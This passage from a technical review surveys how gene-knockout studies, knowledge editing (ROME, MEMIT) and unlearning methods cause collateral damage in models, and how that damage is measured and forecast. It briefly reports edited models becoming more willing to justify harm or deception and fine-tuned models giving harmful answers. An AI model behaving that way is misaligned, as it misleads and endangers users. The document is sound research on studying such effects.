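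A weighted sum of all the enzyme levels explained only 27% of the variation in growth, even though the simulation had no measurement error. Some influential genes, such as *his1*, affected growth mainly in combination with other genes.

### The same deletions in two strains of yeast

The effects of deleting a gene in one species may be a weak guide to the effects of deleting it in a related one. When Barbitoff and colleagues compared genes that mice and humans share, the number of traits a gene affected in one species correlated only weakly with the number in the other (0.26). However, mice and humans are distant relatives, and researchers collect the data on each in different ways. Either difference could weaken the correlation.

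*Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* compares much closer relatives, two strains of the same yeast whose DNA differs by about 0.5%. In each strain, the researchers deleted the same 100 nonessential genes, which all make transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. After each deletion, they measured the activity of more than 5,000 other genes.

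In the first strain, a deletion typically changed the activity of 37 genes, with a range of 1 to 633. Because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, the researchers sorted the genes into 61 modules. The median deletion affected 16 modules.

For the typical deletion, only 15% of the genes affected in the first strain were also affected in the second. These shared effects spanned a median of three modules. For example, deleting *CRZ1* affected 151 genes in 35 modules in the first strain, but only 16 of those genes, in seven modules, were also affected in the second.

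Some of the drop from 16 modules to three occurs because 15% of 37 genes is only five or six genes, too few to span 16 modules. The comparison also depends on a threshold. A change that narrowly passes it in one strain and narrowly misses it in the other counts as unshared. At every other threshold the researchers tried, the unshared effects still involved more modules than the shared ones.

The shared effects were more closely related to the deleted gene's function. Among them, 10.8% involved genes that the deleted transcription factor is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the unshared effects. The figure for yeast genes in general is 0.9%, so the unshared effects were no more likely than chance to involve a direct target. For deleted factors that normally increase gene activity, most of the shared effects were decreases, as expected, while the unshared effects were increases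 about as often as decreases.

Knowing a transcription factor's targets would therefore help predict the effects that recur in both strains, but would hardly help with the rest. Even among the shared effects, nearly 90% did not involve a known direct target. These effects may have passed through other genes, or the lists of known targets may be incomplete.

Measurements of 184 features of cell shape showed a similar pattern. A typical deletion altered features in 17 of 28 groups, and the second strain shared 29.8% of the altered features. The exact percentages may not apply to other genes, since transcription factors probably have broader effects than most.

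A larger survey found more agreement between strains. Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019) deleted 3,786 genes in four yeast strains and measured growth under 38 conditions, such as heat or a lack of amino acids (*The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*). On average, 18.5% of a deletion's effects differed between two strains, but only 9% to 24% of the effects in any one strain appeared in all four.

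The studies' results differ partly because they counted shared effects differently. Galardini and colleagues left out cases where they could not tell whether an effect was shared, while the two-strain study counted an effect as unshared whenever it was not significant in the second strain. Errors in one of the four strains' deletion collections probably also made that strain look more different from the others than it is.

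Galardini and colleagues also found that genes whose effects changed between strains had more interactions than other genes, even among genes with similar numbers of effects. Highly connected genes therefore tend to have effects that are both broader and harder to predict from another strain.

### Backups and compensation

Deleting genes one at a time can also make important genes look unimportant. If two genes encode enzymes that carry out the same reaction, a cell may grow normally when either gene is deleted but die when both are. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality.

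Less extreme cases are common. If two deletions each reduce growth to 90% of normal and act independently, together they should reduce it to 81%. A genetic interaction is negative if the double mutant grows worse than expected, and positive if it grows better. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* covers about 23 million double mutants of yeast. About 550,000 pairs had negative interactions and 350,000 had positive ones, together roughly 4% of all pairs.

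Powell and colleagues think some mouse knockouts appear normal partly because other genes compensate for the missing one. A gene whose deletion has no apparent effect can therefore become important once another gene is missing. *Gene Loss Predictably Drives Evolutionary Adaptation* notes that the same gene can be essential in one yeast strain and dispensable in another.

Organisms can also recover from a deletion over many generations, as new mutations make up for the loss. *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* measured this recovery in yeast. Strains without *tps1* began with a 24.4% fitness disadvantage, and strains without *hxk2* with 24.5%. Those without *tps1* then gained 21.8 percentage points on average, while those without *hxk2* gained only 13.4, so the initial damage poorly predicted how much would remain.

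### What might carry over to neural networks

These studies suggest, again only by analogy, what to measure before an ablation and what to be wary of.

Gene expression has the most natural counterpart in a model. A researcher can run the model on many kinds of text and record how often each component is strongly active. An attention head that is active on code, arithmetic and legal questions seems riskier to remove than one that is active only when a user objects to an answer. This is only a first guess, because an active component's output may have no effect on later layers.

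Counting connections would be less useful for a language model, because its components communicate through the residual stream and almost every component has a link to every later one. A researcher would have to measure how strong the links are. The dispute over hubs suggests also checking whether the linked components do something the model can't do without. A component with a few strong links to the parts that do arithmetic could matter more than one with many links to parts that the model rarely needs.

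Constraint has no obvious counterpart in a trained model. It comes from a population in which harmful variants have died out, while training usually leaves a single set of weights and no record of failed alternatives. A researcher can change a weight slightly and measure how much worse the model gets, but this shows only how sensitive the model is now. It is closer to experimenting on a gene than to examining its evolutionary history.

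The metabolic simulation gives another reason to forecast the loss for each capability separately. Removing a component might slightly affect fifty capabilities without pushing any below the level users need.

Developers could adapt the two-strain experiment by training two models from the same base model with different random seeds, removing the same behavior from both, and comparing the damage. If both models lose a capability, it is more likely that the behavior and the capability depend on something in common, whereas a loss in only one model may be an accident of its training that a general theory of the behavior would probably not predict. Models trained separately from scratch would be harder to compare. Two yeast strains have matching genes because they share an ancestor, but the twelfth attention head in one model may do a different job from the twelfth head in another.

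Ablating components in pairs would reveal some of the backups that hide a component's role, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs to test. Recovery over generations is most like further training after a removal. The two yeast strains that started equally weak recovered by different amounts. If the same happens in models, a method that correctly predicts which removal does more immediate damage could still be wrong about which leaves more damage after retraining.

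## Locality: what knowledge edits change besides their target

Knowledge editing is a useful test case for collateral damage because the intended change is so small, often a single fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give the example of an edit that makes baseball Michael Jordan's sport. The edit succeeds if the model now completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". It generalizes if the model gives the same answer to reworded questions. It is local if the model still answers "basketball" for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. (Many papers call success *efficacy* and locality *specificity*.)

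The usual locality tests use facts that closely resemble the edited one. A model can pass them even after losing most of its general ability. Some researchers now search for side effects that existing tests don't cover.

### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Two influential editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of each layer as a memory. Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one token position at a time. It turns the residual stream into a long vector of neuron activations, k, multiplies k by a weight matrix, W, and adds the result back to the residual stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call k a key and Wk a value. At the last token of a subject's name, the key identifies the subject and the value encodes what the model has learned about it.

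ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) has four steps:

1. Choose a layer with the help of causal tracing, which measures how much restoring an activation helps a model recall a fact when noise hides the subject.
2. Find the key. Give the model 50 short random texts that end in "Michael Jordan" and average the keys at the last token of the name. Call the average k\*.
3. Find the value. Search for a vector v\* that makes "baseball" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original ones.
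4. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already stored in the memory, estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse keeps the change small along patterns common in ordinary keys.

It follows from this formula how far an edit spills over. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times

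s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If s is 0.2 for Larry Bird, the layer's output for him shifts by a fifth of the change that gave Jordan a new sport. A researcher can calculate s before changing any weights, so it is a simple geometric predictor of side effects. But s describes only one layer's output, and later layers may cancel or amplify the change.

For other questions about Jordan himself, s is close to 1. The model processes text from left to right, so its key for "Michael Jordan" is the same whether the next words are about his sport or his birthplace. Only the choice of v\* protects the model's answers about his birthplace.

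MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) inserts many facts at once. ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main difference between the two methods' objectives. The change to a layer's weights is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the differences between the desired values and the current ones, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ protects the old associations more and fits the new ones less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

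### Scoring an edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement to insert, reworded prompts to test generalization, and prompts about neighbors, which are similar subjects for which the original answer is true. The neighborhood score is the share of neighbor prompts for which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one.

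Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a version that also registers smaller shifts. If p is the probability of the inserted answer before the edit and p′ is its probability afterwards, the score for one neighbor is

1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest change possible from p, so the score is 1 if nothing changed and 0 if the probability moved as far as it could. Here are both versions for the Jordan edit, with invented probabilities:

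| Neighbor | "Baseball" before | "Baseball" after | "Basketball" after | True answer still ahead? | Hase and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.97 |
| Magic Johnson | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Larry Bird | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | No | 0.60 |

For Magic Johnson, the second score is 1 − 0.24/0.96 = 0.75. After the edit, the true answer stays ahead for two of the three neighbors, so the neighborhood score is 67%. The second score averages 0.77.

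By these standards, single ROME edits do well. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report 99.9% success, 99.1% generalization and a neighborhood score of 78.9%. The unedited model already preferred some wrong answers and had a neighborhood score of 83.0%, so the edits lowered the score by about four points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact also succeeded, but its neighborhood score was 10.3%.

The measured damage depends heavily on which facts are tested. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests locality with randomly chosen unrelated facts. Accuracy on those facts barely changed, from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the same model lowered the neighborhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but Meng and colleagues conclude that random facts are a poor test because damage is most likely to reach related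 subjects.

### What the neighborhood score misses

The neighborhood score tests the same relation on other subjects, so it covers the sport that Kobe Bryant plays but not Jordan's birthplace, arithmetic or coding. It also compares only two answers. Suppose an edit damages the model so badly that, for all three neighbors in the table, "baseball" has a probability of 0.0001 and "basketball" has 0.0002. The true answer is still more likely each time, so the score rises to 100%. Hase and colleagues' version rises from 0.77 to 0.94.

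After Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another, its success, generalization and neighborhood scores were all between 50.2% and 50.4%, about what coin flips would give. The neighborhood score compares two probabilities, so a score near 50% can hide a general collapse. After 10,000 ROME edits from zsRE, the same model answered only 0.9% of unrelated questions correctly, down from 27.0%. Tests on random facts, in turn, can miss damage to facts closely related to the edited one.

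A method can also score well on locality by failing to edit. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, compared 13 methods after 1,000 edits in a row. The table shows five of them on Llama-3-8B, with the sums added here:

| Method | Success (%) | Specificity (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 21.8 | 78.1 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 33.8 | 68.2 | 102.0 |
| MEMIT | 48.0 | 52.5 | 100.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 73.3 | 173.0 |
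| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 75.7 | 175.6 |

GRACE had the highest specificity of all 13 methods and the lowest success. Such cases are easy to spot by adding the two scores, which must total 100 if a model prefers the new answer equally often for edited subjects and for their neighbors. The total is roughly 100 for an unedited model, and it was also roughly 100 for the Llama model after edits with GRACE, ROME or MEMIT. FisherEdit and AlphaEdit, which tries to keep edits out of directions that existing knowledge uses, changed answers about the edited subjects far more than answers about their neighbors. But Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit noticeably lowered the model's scores in programming and on difficult science questions.

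### How damage builds up over many edits

Small side effects can add up to a large one if a developer keeps editing the same weights. Suppose each edit changes the output for some unrelated key by 1% of a typical edit's size. After 1,000 edits, the total change is about 32% of a typical edit's size if the changes point in random directions (0.01 × √1,000), and ten times a typical edit's size if they all point the same way.

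In their MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked well for up to ten edits and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J all at once with 98.9% success, and the neighborhood score fell only from 83.5% to 73.7%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) then used MEMIT to insert facts one at a time, and the neighborhood score declined continuously. The score also declined continuously with ROME, and the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as it did with MEMIT. With both methods, performance declined gradually and then collapsed suddenly.

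Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured damage at different distances from the target. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented authors, and used ROME to replace the answers to a tenth of the questions with the word "dummy". They then scored the model's other answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct ones, and compared the results with a model that had never seen the removed facts. The edited model scored 0.089 on the remaining invented authors, against 0.976 for the comparison model, 0.126 against 0.923 on real authors, and 0.626 against 0.897 on facts about the world. Damage was worst close to the target, though we can't tell from these scores whether the model lost knowledge or learned to answer "dummy" to questions about authors.

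*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that locality tests can miss a collapse. Anand made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, yet edit success was still perfect and the locality scores showed no sign of damage.

MMLU can also miss damage. Anand gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned and measured how strongly they preferred the learned answer to the one in the passage. This preference normally varies from fact to fact. After 1,000 cautious edits with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, one model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but its preference varied 36% less across unedited facts.

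MEMIT lowered MMLU accuracy from 62.75% to 60.50%, while one random change to the weights lowered it to 37.25%. Yet MEMIT did more harm to selective prediction, a model's ability to withhold answers it is likely to get wrong (0.102 against 0.088, where higher is worse). A forecast of lost accuracy would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order for anyone who relies on a model's confidence.

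Other comparisons from 2026 also found severe losses, but after very different numbers of edits. In *ManiEdit* (2026), the edits were passages of free text instead of short facts. After 100 edits with either AnyEdit or RECT, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to almost zero on three language tasks. Guessing would score about 50% because each task has only two possible answers, so a score near zero means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

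A third method, MOSE, reached nearly zero by 500 edits. But *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, found that it preserved general abilities well on a Llama model with CounterFact edits. Even for a single method, then, the damage depends on the model and the kind of edit as well as the number of edits.

Some newer methods preserve general abilities through many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older methods caused sharp declines on most general tasks after 5,000 edits, while its own method left most scores near their original level after 10,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a separate memory for short phrases, and kept over 96% of the average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits, with a larger loss on paraphrase detection. Both methods were tested by their inventors, and MOSE shows that such results can be much worse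 in another setting. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance eventually declined with every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B, though at different times.

The collapse may occur because repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links these directions to general ability and reports that their disruption closely tracked the loss of ability. Protecting them preserved much of the ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits, which is stronger evidence for this explanation than the correlation alone. If the explanation is right, estimating beforehand how much an edit would disrupt these directions could help predict the damage.

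### Searching for side effects nobody listed

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what might go wrong. The automated audit by Pope and colleagues, which found the drift towards Albanian and Soviet politics, instead generates its own list of possible differences. It groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the original and the modified model. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ.

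A second language model then tests the description on new answers. It receives one answer at a time, without a label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each model. The audit keeps a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

Pope and colleagues first checked the audit on differences they had created by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a personality, such as that of a Buddhist or a narcissist. The audit identified the personality in every run, for all 36 personalities. In the Harry Potter comparison, none of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed, which shows that the audit doesn't find differences everywhere.

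After the ten ROME edits to Llama 3, about 91 of 200 descriptions passed, compared with about 11 of 200 after the Harry Potter unlearning. Besides the political drift, the edited model tended to turn conversations into assessments, with rating scales and diagnostic labels. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Pope and colleagues suspect the assessments come from the question format of the edit prompts.

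The standard measurements showed little of this. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, and the average locality score was 0.80. One edit made Tirana the answer to a question about where Abel Seyler lived when he died. It had a perfect locality score of 1.0, although Pope and colleagues give it as an example of a possible source of the Albanian theme.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may be false. The results also depend on the model that does the scoring. When Pope and colleagues replaced it with two others, the average number of descriptions that passed for each set of prompts fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other. They also audited only one set of ten edits. Repeating the audit after a random weight change of the same size would show how much of the drift comes from the content of the edits.

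### Does MNEME predict side effects?

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare the internals of the original and modified models. Their method, MNEME, trains a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one direction in each model. If a feature's direction is long in the original model and short in the modified one, the modification has probably suppressed that feature. A language model then describes the features and sorts them into subjects such as chemistry.

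To test the method, Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then checked whether MNEME's list of affected subjects matched the MMLU subjects whose scores had changed. MNEME's accuracy was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing.

The results on other modifications are harder to interpret. One model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. MNEME's accuracy at finding the harmful features was 68.2% in the paper's results table but 50% in its introduction. In the table, precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall, which happens when every item in a test is a real change. A method that flagged everything would score 100% on such a test.

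MNEME can't start until the modified model exists, although the paper's subtitle mentions predicting side effects. Its crosscoder trains on the activations of both models over about 200 million tokens of general text. MNEME can save a developer from guessing which benchmarks to run, and it doesn't need the data used for the modification. But it detects changes in M_R rather than forecasting them from M. The same is true of Pope and colleagues' audit, which they describe as a tool for use after an intervention.

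One baseline in Kassem and colleagues' experiments can be used as a forecast because it requires only a description of the modification. They asked GPT-4o which subjects seemed related to the modification. On MMLU-Pro, its guesses scored 46.2%, compared with 92.2% for MNEME. But when they fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions, which can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, GPT-4o did about as well as MNEME, scoring 94.1% to MNEME's 92.9%.

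For a few edits, testing afterwards may be enough. In the MEMIT experiments, 10,000 ROME edits took about 12 hours, or about four seconds each, and at Pope and colleagues' prices an audit with 200 descriptions costs about $20. A developer can edit a copy of the model, audit it and discard it if necessary. This works less well for thousands of successive edits, because damage can build up slowly before the model suddenly collapses. A clean audit after the first hundred edits therefore doesn't show that the rest will be safe.

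## Entanglement: overlap between what is removed and what is kept

In ROME's formula, an edit to one subject also affects another in proportion to how similar their keys are. Entanglement applies the same idea to whole bodies of text. If a model represents biology and medicine in much the same way, unlearning biology should also damage its knowledge of medicine. This intuition had only indirect support until September 2026, when Wybitul and colleagues tested it on six models that differed in how far apart their representations of biology and everything else were.

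### What overlaps

To measure entanglement, a researcher runs the model on texts from the forget set and the retain set, records the activations at some layer, and averages them over each text. Each text becomes a point in a high-dimensional space. The two sets form two clouds of points, and entanglement is the overlap between them.

Entanglement differs from topic similarity, which is a property of the texts and doesn't depend on the model. Two models trained on the same encyclopedia can represent biology and chemistry at different distances from each other. Entanglement also differs from the angle between two behavior directions. The angle compares two single vectors and ignores how widely the examples scatter, but two sets of examples with distant centers can still overlap if both are broad.

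### Three measures of overlap

The Variance Entanglement Score (VES) comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. It divides the spread within the clouds by the distance between them:

VES = (S_R + S_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

S_R is the average squared distance of the retain points from their own center, μ_R. S_F and μ_F are the same quantities for the forget points, and μ is the center of all the points. A higher score means more entanglement.

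Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares points in pairs. It uses a similarity function k that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). Then

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(f, f′) − 2 × average k(r, f)

where r and r′ are retain points and f and f′ are forget points. If the clouds coincide, points are as similar across clouds as within them, and the result is zero.

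The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one cloud would have to move to become the other. It projects both clouds onto a random line, sorts the points along it, pairs the lowest retain point with the lowest forget point and so on, and averages the squared gaps. It repeats this for many lines and averages the results. Higher values of both MMD and this distance mean less entanglement.

The following invented example has two points in each cloud and one dimension, so a single line is enough. For MMD, σ is 1 and the averages include each point paired with itself.

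| Retain points | Forget points | VES | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 4, 6 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0, 6 | 2, 4 | infinite | 0.93 | 4 |

In the first row, each cloud has a spread of 1 and its center lies 2 from the overall center, so the VES is (1 + 1) / ½(4 + 4) = 0.5. In the second row, the points interleave, and all three measures show more overlap. The third row shows a weakness of the VES. The retain points lie on either side of the forget points, so the centers coincide and the score is infinite, even though the clouds don't mix.

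### Why the earlier evidence was indirect

In a study of image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each training image lay from the center of all the training images. They used these distances to build three forget sets of 3,000 images each. For CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. After unlearning each set, they compared the result with a classifier retrained from scratch without those images. Every unlearning method came closer to the retrained classifier on the least entangled set than on the most entangled one.

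But the three sets also differed in how much the classifier had memorized their images. An image's memorization score is the increase in the chance of classifying it correctly when it is in the training data. The average score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled. Zhao and colleagues had found that most methods do worse on memorized images.

Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because methods that randomly relabel the deleted images did better on memorized images but very badly when entanglement was high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wrong label on one image also pushes its close neighbors towards the wrong class.

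Different measures can show very different changes in entanglement. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more kinds of object, the entanglement score quadrupled between the lowest and highest sets, while MMD changed by less than 0.1%.

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the training text instead. They fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people and then tried to remove some of the facts. Removing one fact while keeping others from the same paragraph was much harder than removing whole paragraphs. Removing a single fact became easier when each fact had its own sentence. Rewriting the text probably changes how a model represents the facts, but it may also change how well the model learns each one.

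Other researchers kept the model and data the same and designed unlearning methods that reduce overlap. If such a method does less damage, the reason may be the reduced overlap or something else new about the method.

### How selective gradient masking separates a subject

Wybitul and colleagues needed models that differed in entanglement but could go through the same unlearning with the same data. They made these models with selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed this method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to confine a capability to a small part of a model so that developers can later delete that part.

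In every layer, the procedure reserves 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. It then treats three groups of training text differently:

- For biology articles, the model processes the text as usual, and training computes a gradient, the adjustment to each weight that would reduce the model's error. It then sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns.
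- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is off while the model processes the text, so the rest of the model has to learn to manage without it.
- For all remaining articles, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

Some biology inevitably ends up in the last group, since an article about medicine may explain how cells work. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled material like this still mostly changes the reserved part, an effect known as absorption. They think that once the reserved part has begun to specialize, related text uses it more, so training on that text adjusts it more.

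They measured absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the reserved part assigned to Spanish. The model saw 144 million tokens of Spanish without masking. After they deleted the reserved part, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. A model trained on Wikipedia with masking needed only about 5% more computation to learn other subjects as well as an ordinary model.

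Masking probably separates the activations for biology texts from those for other texts because the model comes to rely on certain components for biology and learns to process other texts without them. The final activations for biology texts then contain a contribution from these components that is mostly missing for other texts.

### Unlearning biology from six models

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of them from biology articles. One model was trained without masking, one with masking throughout, and four with masking only for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the steps. Spreading the masked steps across training would not have produced such a gradual range of separation, because absorption would have separated biology strongly even with little masking. The reserved part stayed in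 place after training, and the unlearning methods were given no information about it.

Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to six even steps. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues also measured the overlap between general articles and articles on adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science), which masking was not meant to separate. These moved apart a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that unlabeled biology in the adjacent articles caused this smaller separation.

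They then unlearned biology from every model with weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU, using five random seeds per setting. The table compares the damage at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Each figure is the rise in loss for the model without masking divided by the rise for the most separated models.

| Method | General subjects | Adjacent subjects |
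|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 | about 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. Grouping the models by damage gives the same two groups as grouping them by entanglement, and the model without masking did worst at every level of forgetting. With weight divergence, the averages differ in the same direction, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

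RMU's results are less regular. The model with 20% masking did about as well as the well-separated models, although it is in the entangled group according to the measures. RMU's effect on general subjects was about a hundred times smaller than weight divergence's, so the factor of four applies to a very small loss. On adjacent subjects, the differences may have been too small to detect. RMU can still do harm when the average loss is small, as Ko and colleagues' tests on neighboring questions showed.

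Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. The most obvious alternative explanation is that masking concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons. Unlearning might then do less damage because it needs to change fewer weights, whether or not the clouds overlap. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so some differences between levels may be due to chance. A useful control would be to mask another subject, such as history, and then unlearn biology. If the damage fell just as much, the separation of biology would not be the reason.

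Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the forget set and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It is weaker evidence that an entanglement score can predict that damage in practice, because the experiment compares whole models, while a developer usually has one model and wants to know which of its capabilities will get worse.

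### Damage gathers near what was removed

Within one model, the simplest forecast is that the material closest to the forget set will suffer most. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a linear model predicts a number from a vector of features, and gradient ascent deliberately raises its error on one deleted example, x_f. Each step moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q changes in proportion to x_q·x_f. Compared with a model retrained without the deleted example, the average extra squared error on x_q is approximately

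c × (x_q·x_f)²

where c is the same for every retained example. If all the vectors have length one, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with a cosine of 0.3.

They call this pattern localized collateral forgetting, and a test on CIFAR-100 shows that an average can hide it. They deleted half of the couch images from the training data. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all the retained training images was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for a retrained classifier. On the retained couches alone, it was 66.6%, compared with 99.7%. The classifier still recognized 68.6% of the deleted couches, so gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the retained couches about as much as on the deleted ones.

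Further training on the retained images may not fully repair this. Dolgova and Stich show that, for another simple model, such training can restore the right predictions on those images while the model still misclassifies new images that resemble the deleted ones. Their method trains a small classifier on the retained images closest to the deleted ones and uses its predictions, rather than random labels, as targets for the deleted images. With this method, accuracy was 97.4% on the retained couches and 53.4% on the deleted ones, close to the retrained classifier's 47.4%.

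The method sets the number of neighbors to include by applying a single step of gradient ascent to a copy of the classifier and checking which retained images lose accuracy. This check is used only for setup, but it could also predict, with little compute, where damage will occur. So far the evidence for this whole approach comes from image classifiers.

Studies of language models have found a similar pattern. In *GONE* (2026), answer probabilities after unlearning were lower for the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones, with a gap of 10% between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that a model's answers changed more on examples close to the forget set, and proposes training more often on the retained examples nearby.

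*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored individual facts by how strongly they were connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily than other facts (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, they recalled well-connected facts less easily than other facts in all eight combinations of subject and model (−0.14 to −0.25). The paper attributes this to gradient ascent repeatedly disturbing the weights these facts share. However, these negative correlations are weak, and the relationship stayed positive after a gentler method, first used to make a model forget Harry Potter.

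### Forecasting damage from the texts

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage from unlearning before doing any. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from ten Wikipedia topics, used three methods to remove each set from two language models, and measured the rise in perplexity on all the topics. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the damage was smaller on less related text but still considerable on unrelated topics. Perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget sets, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on different topics. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

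Their forecast uses 80 features of the forget set and of the passages at risk, such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' centers. It predicts the damage relative to the amount of forgetting. On a topic that the forecast had never seen, it explained between 26% and 89% of the variance, depending on the model, the unlearning method and the statistical technique. The distance between centers was the most informative feature. Used alone on Llama, it gave rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the real damage, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for all the features together. (The paper also reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for one of these methods under what seems to be the same test, so the forecast's true accuracy is uncertain.)

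This forecast measures topic similarity, because its distances come from a separate sentence encoder, not from the model that will undergo unlearning. Its features would be identical for all six of Wybitul and colleagues' models, even though the damage to those models differed by up to a factor of four. It also requires data from earlier unlearning runs on the same model. Su and colleagues recommend using it to decide which forget sets to examine first, but still expect developers to test the model afterwards.

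### Does reducing the overlap reduce the damage?

If overlap causes damage, keeping it out of an unlearning update should help. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting that fact or by forgetting what "capital" means. They found that the update for removing the fact about France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for removing "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and about 0.08 with updates for more distant facts.

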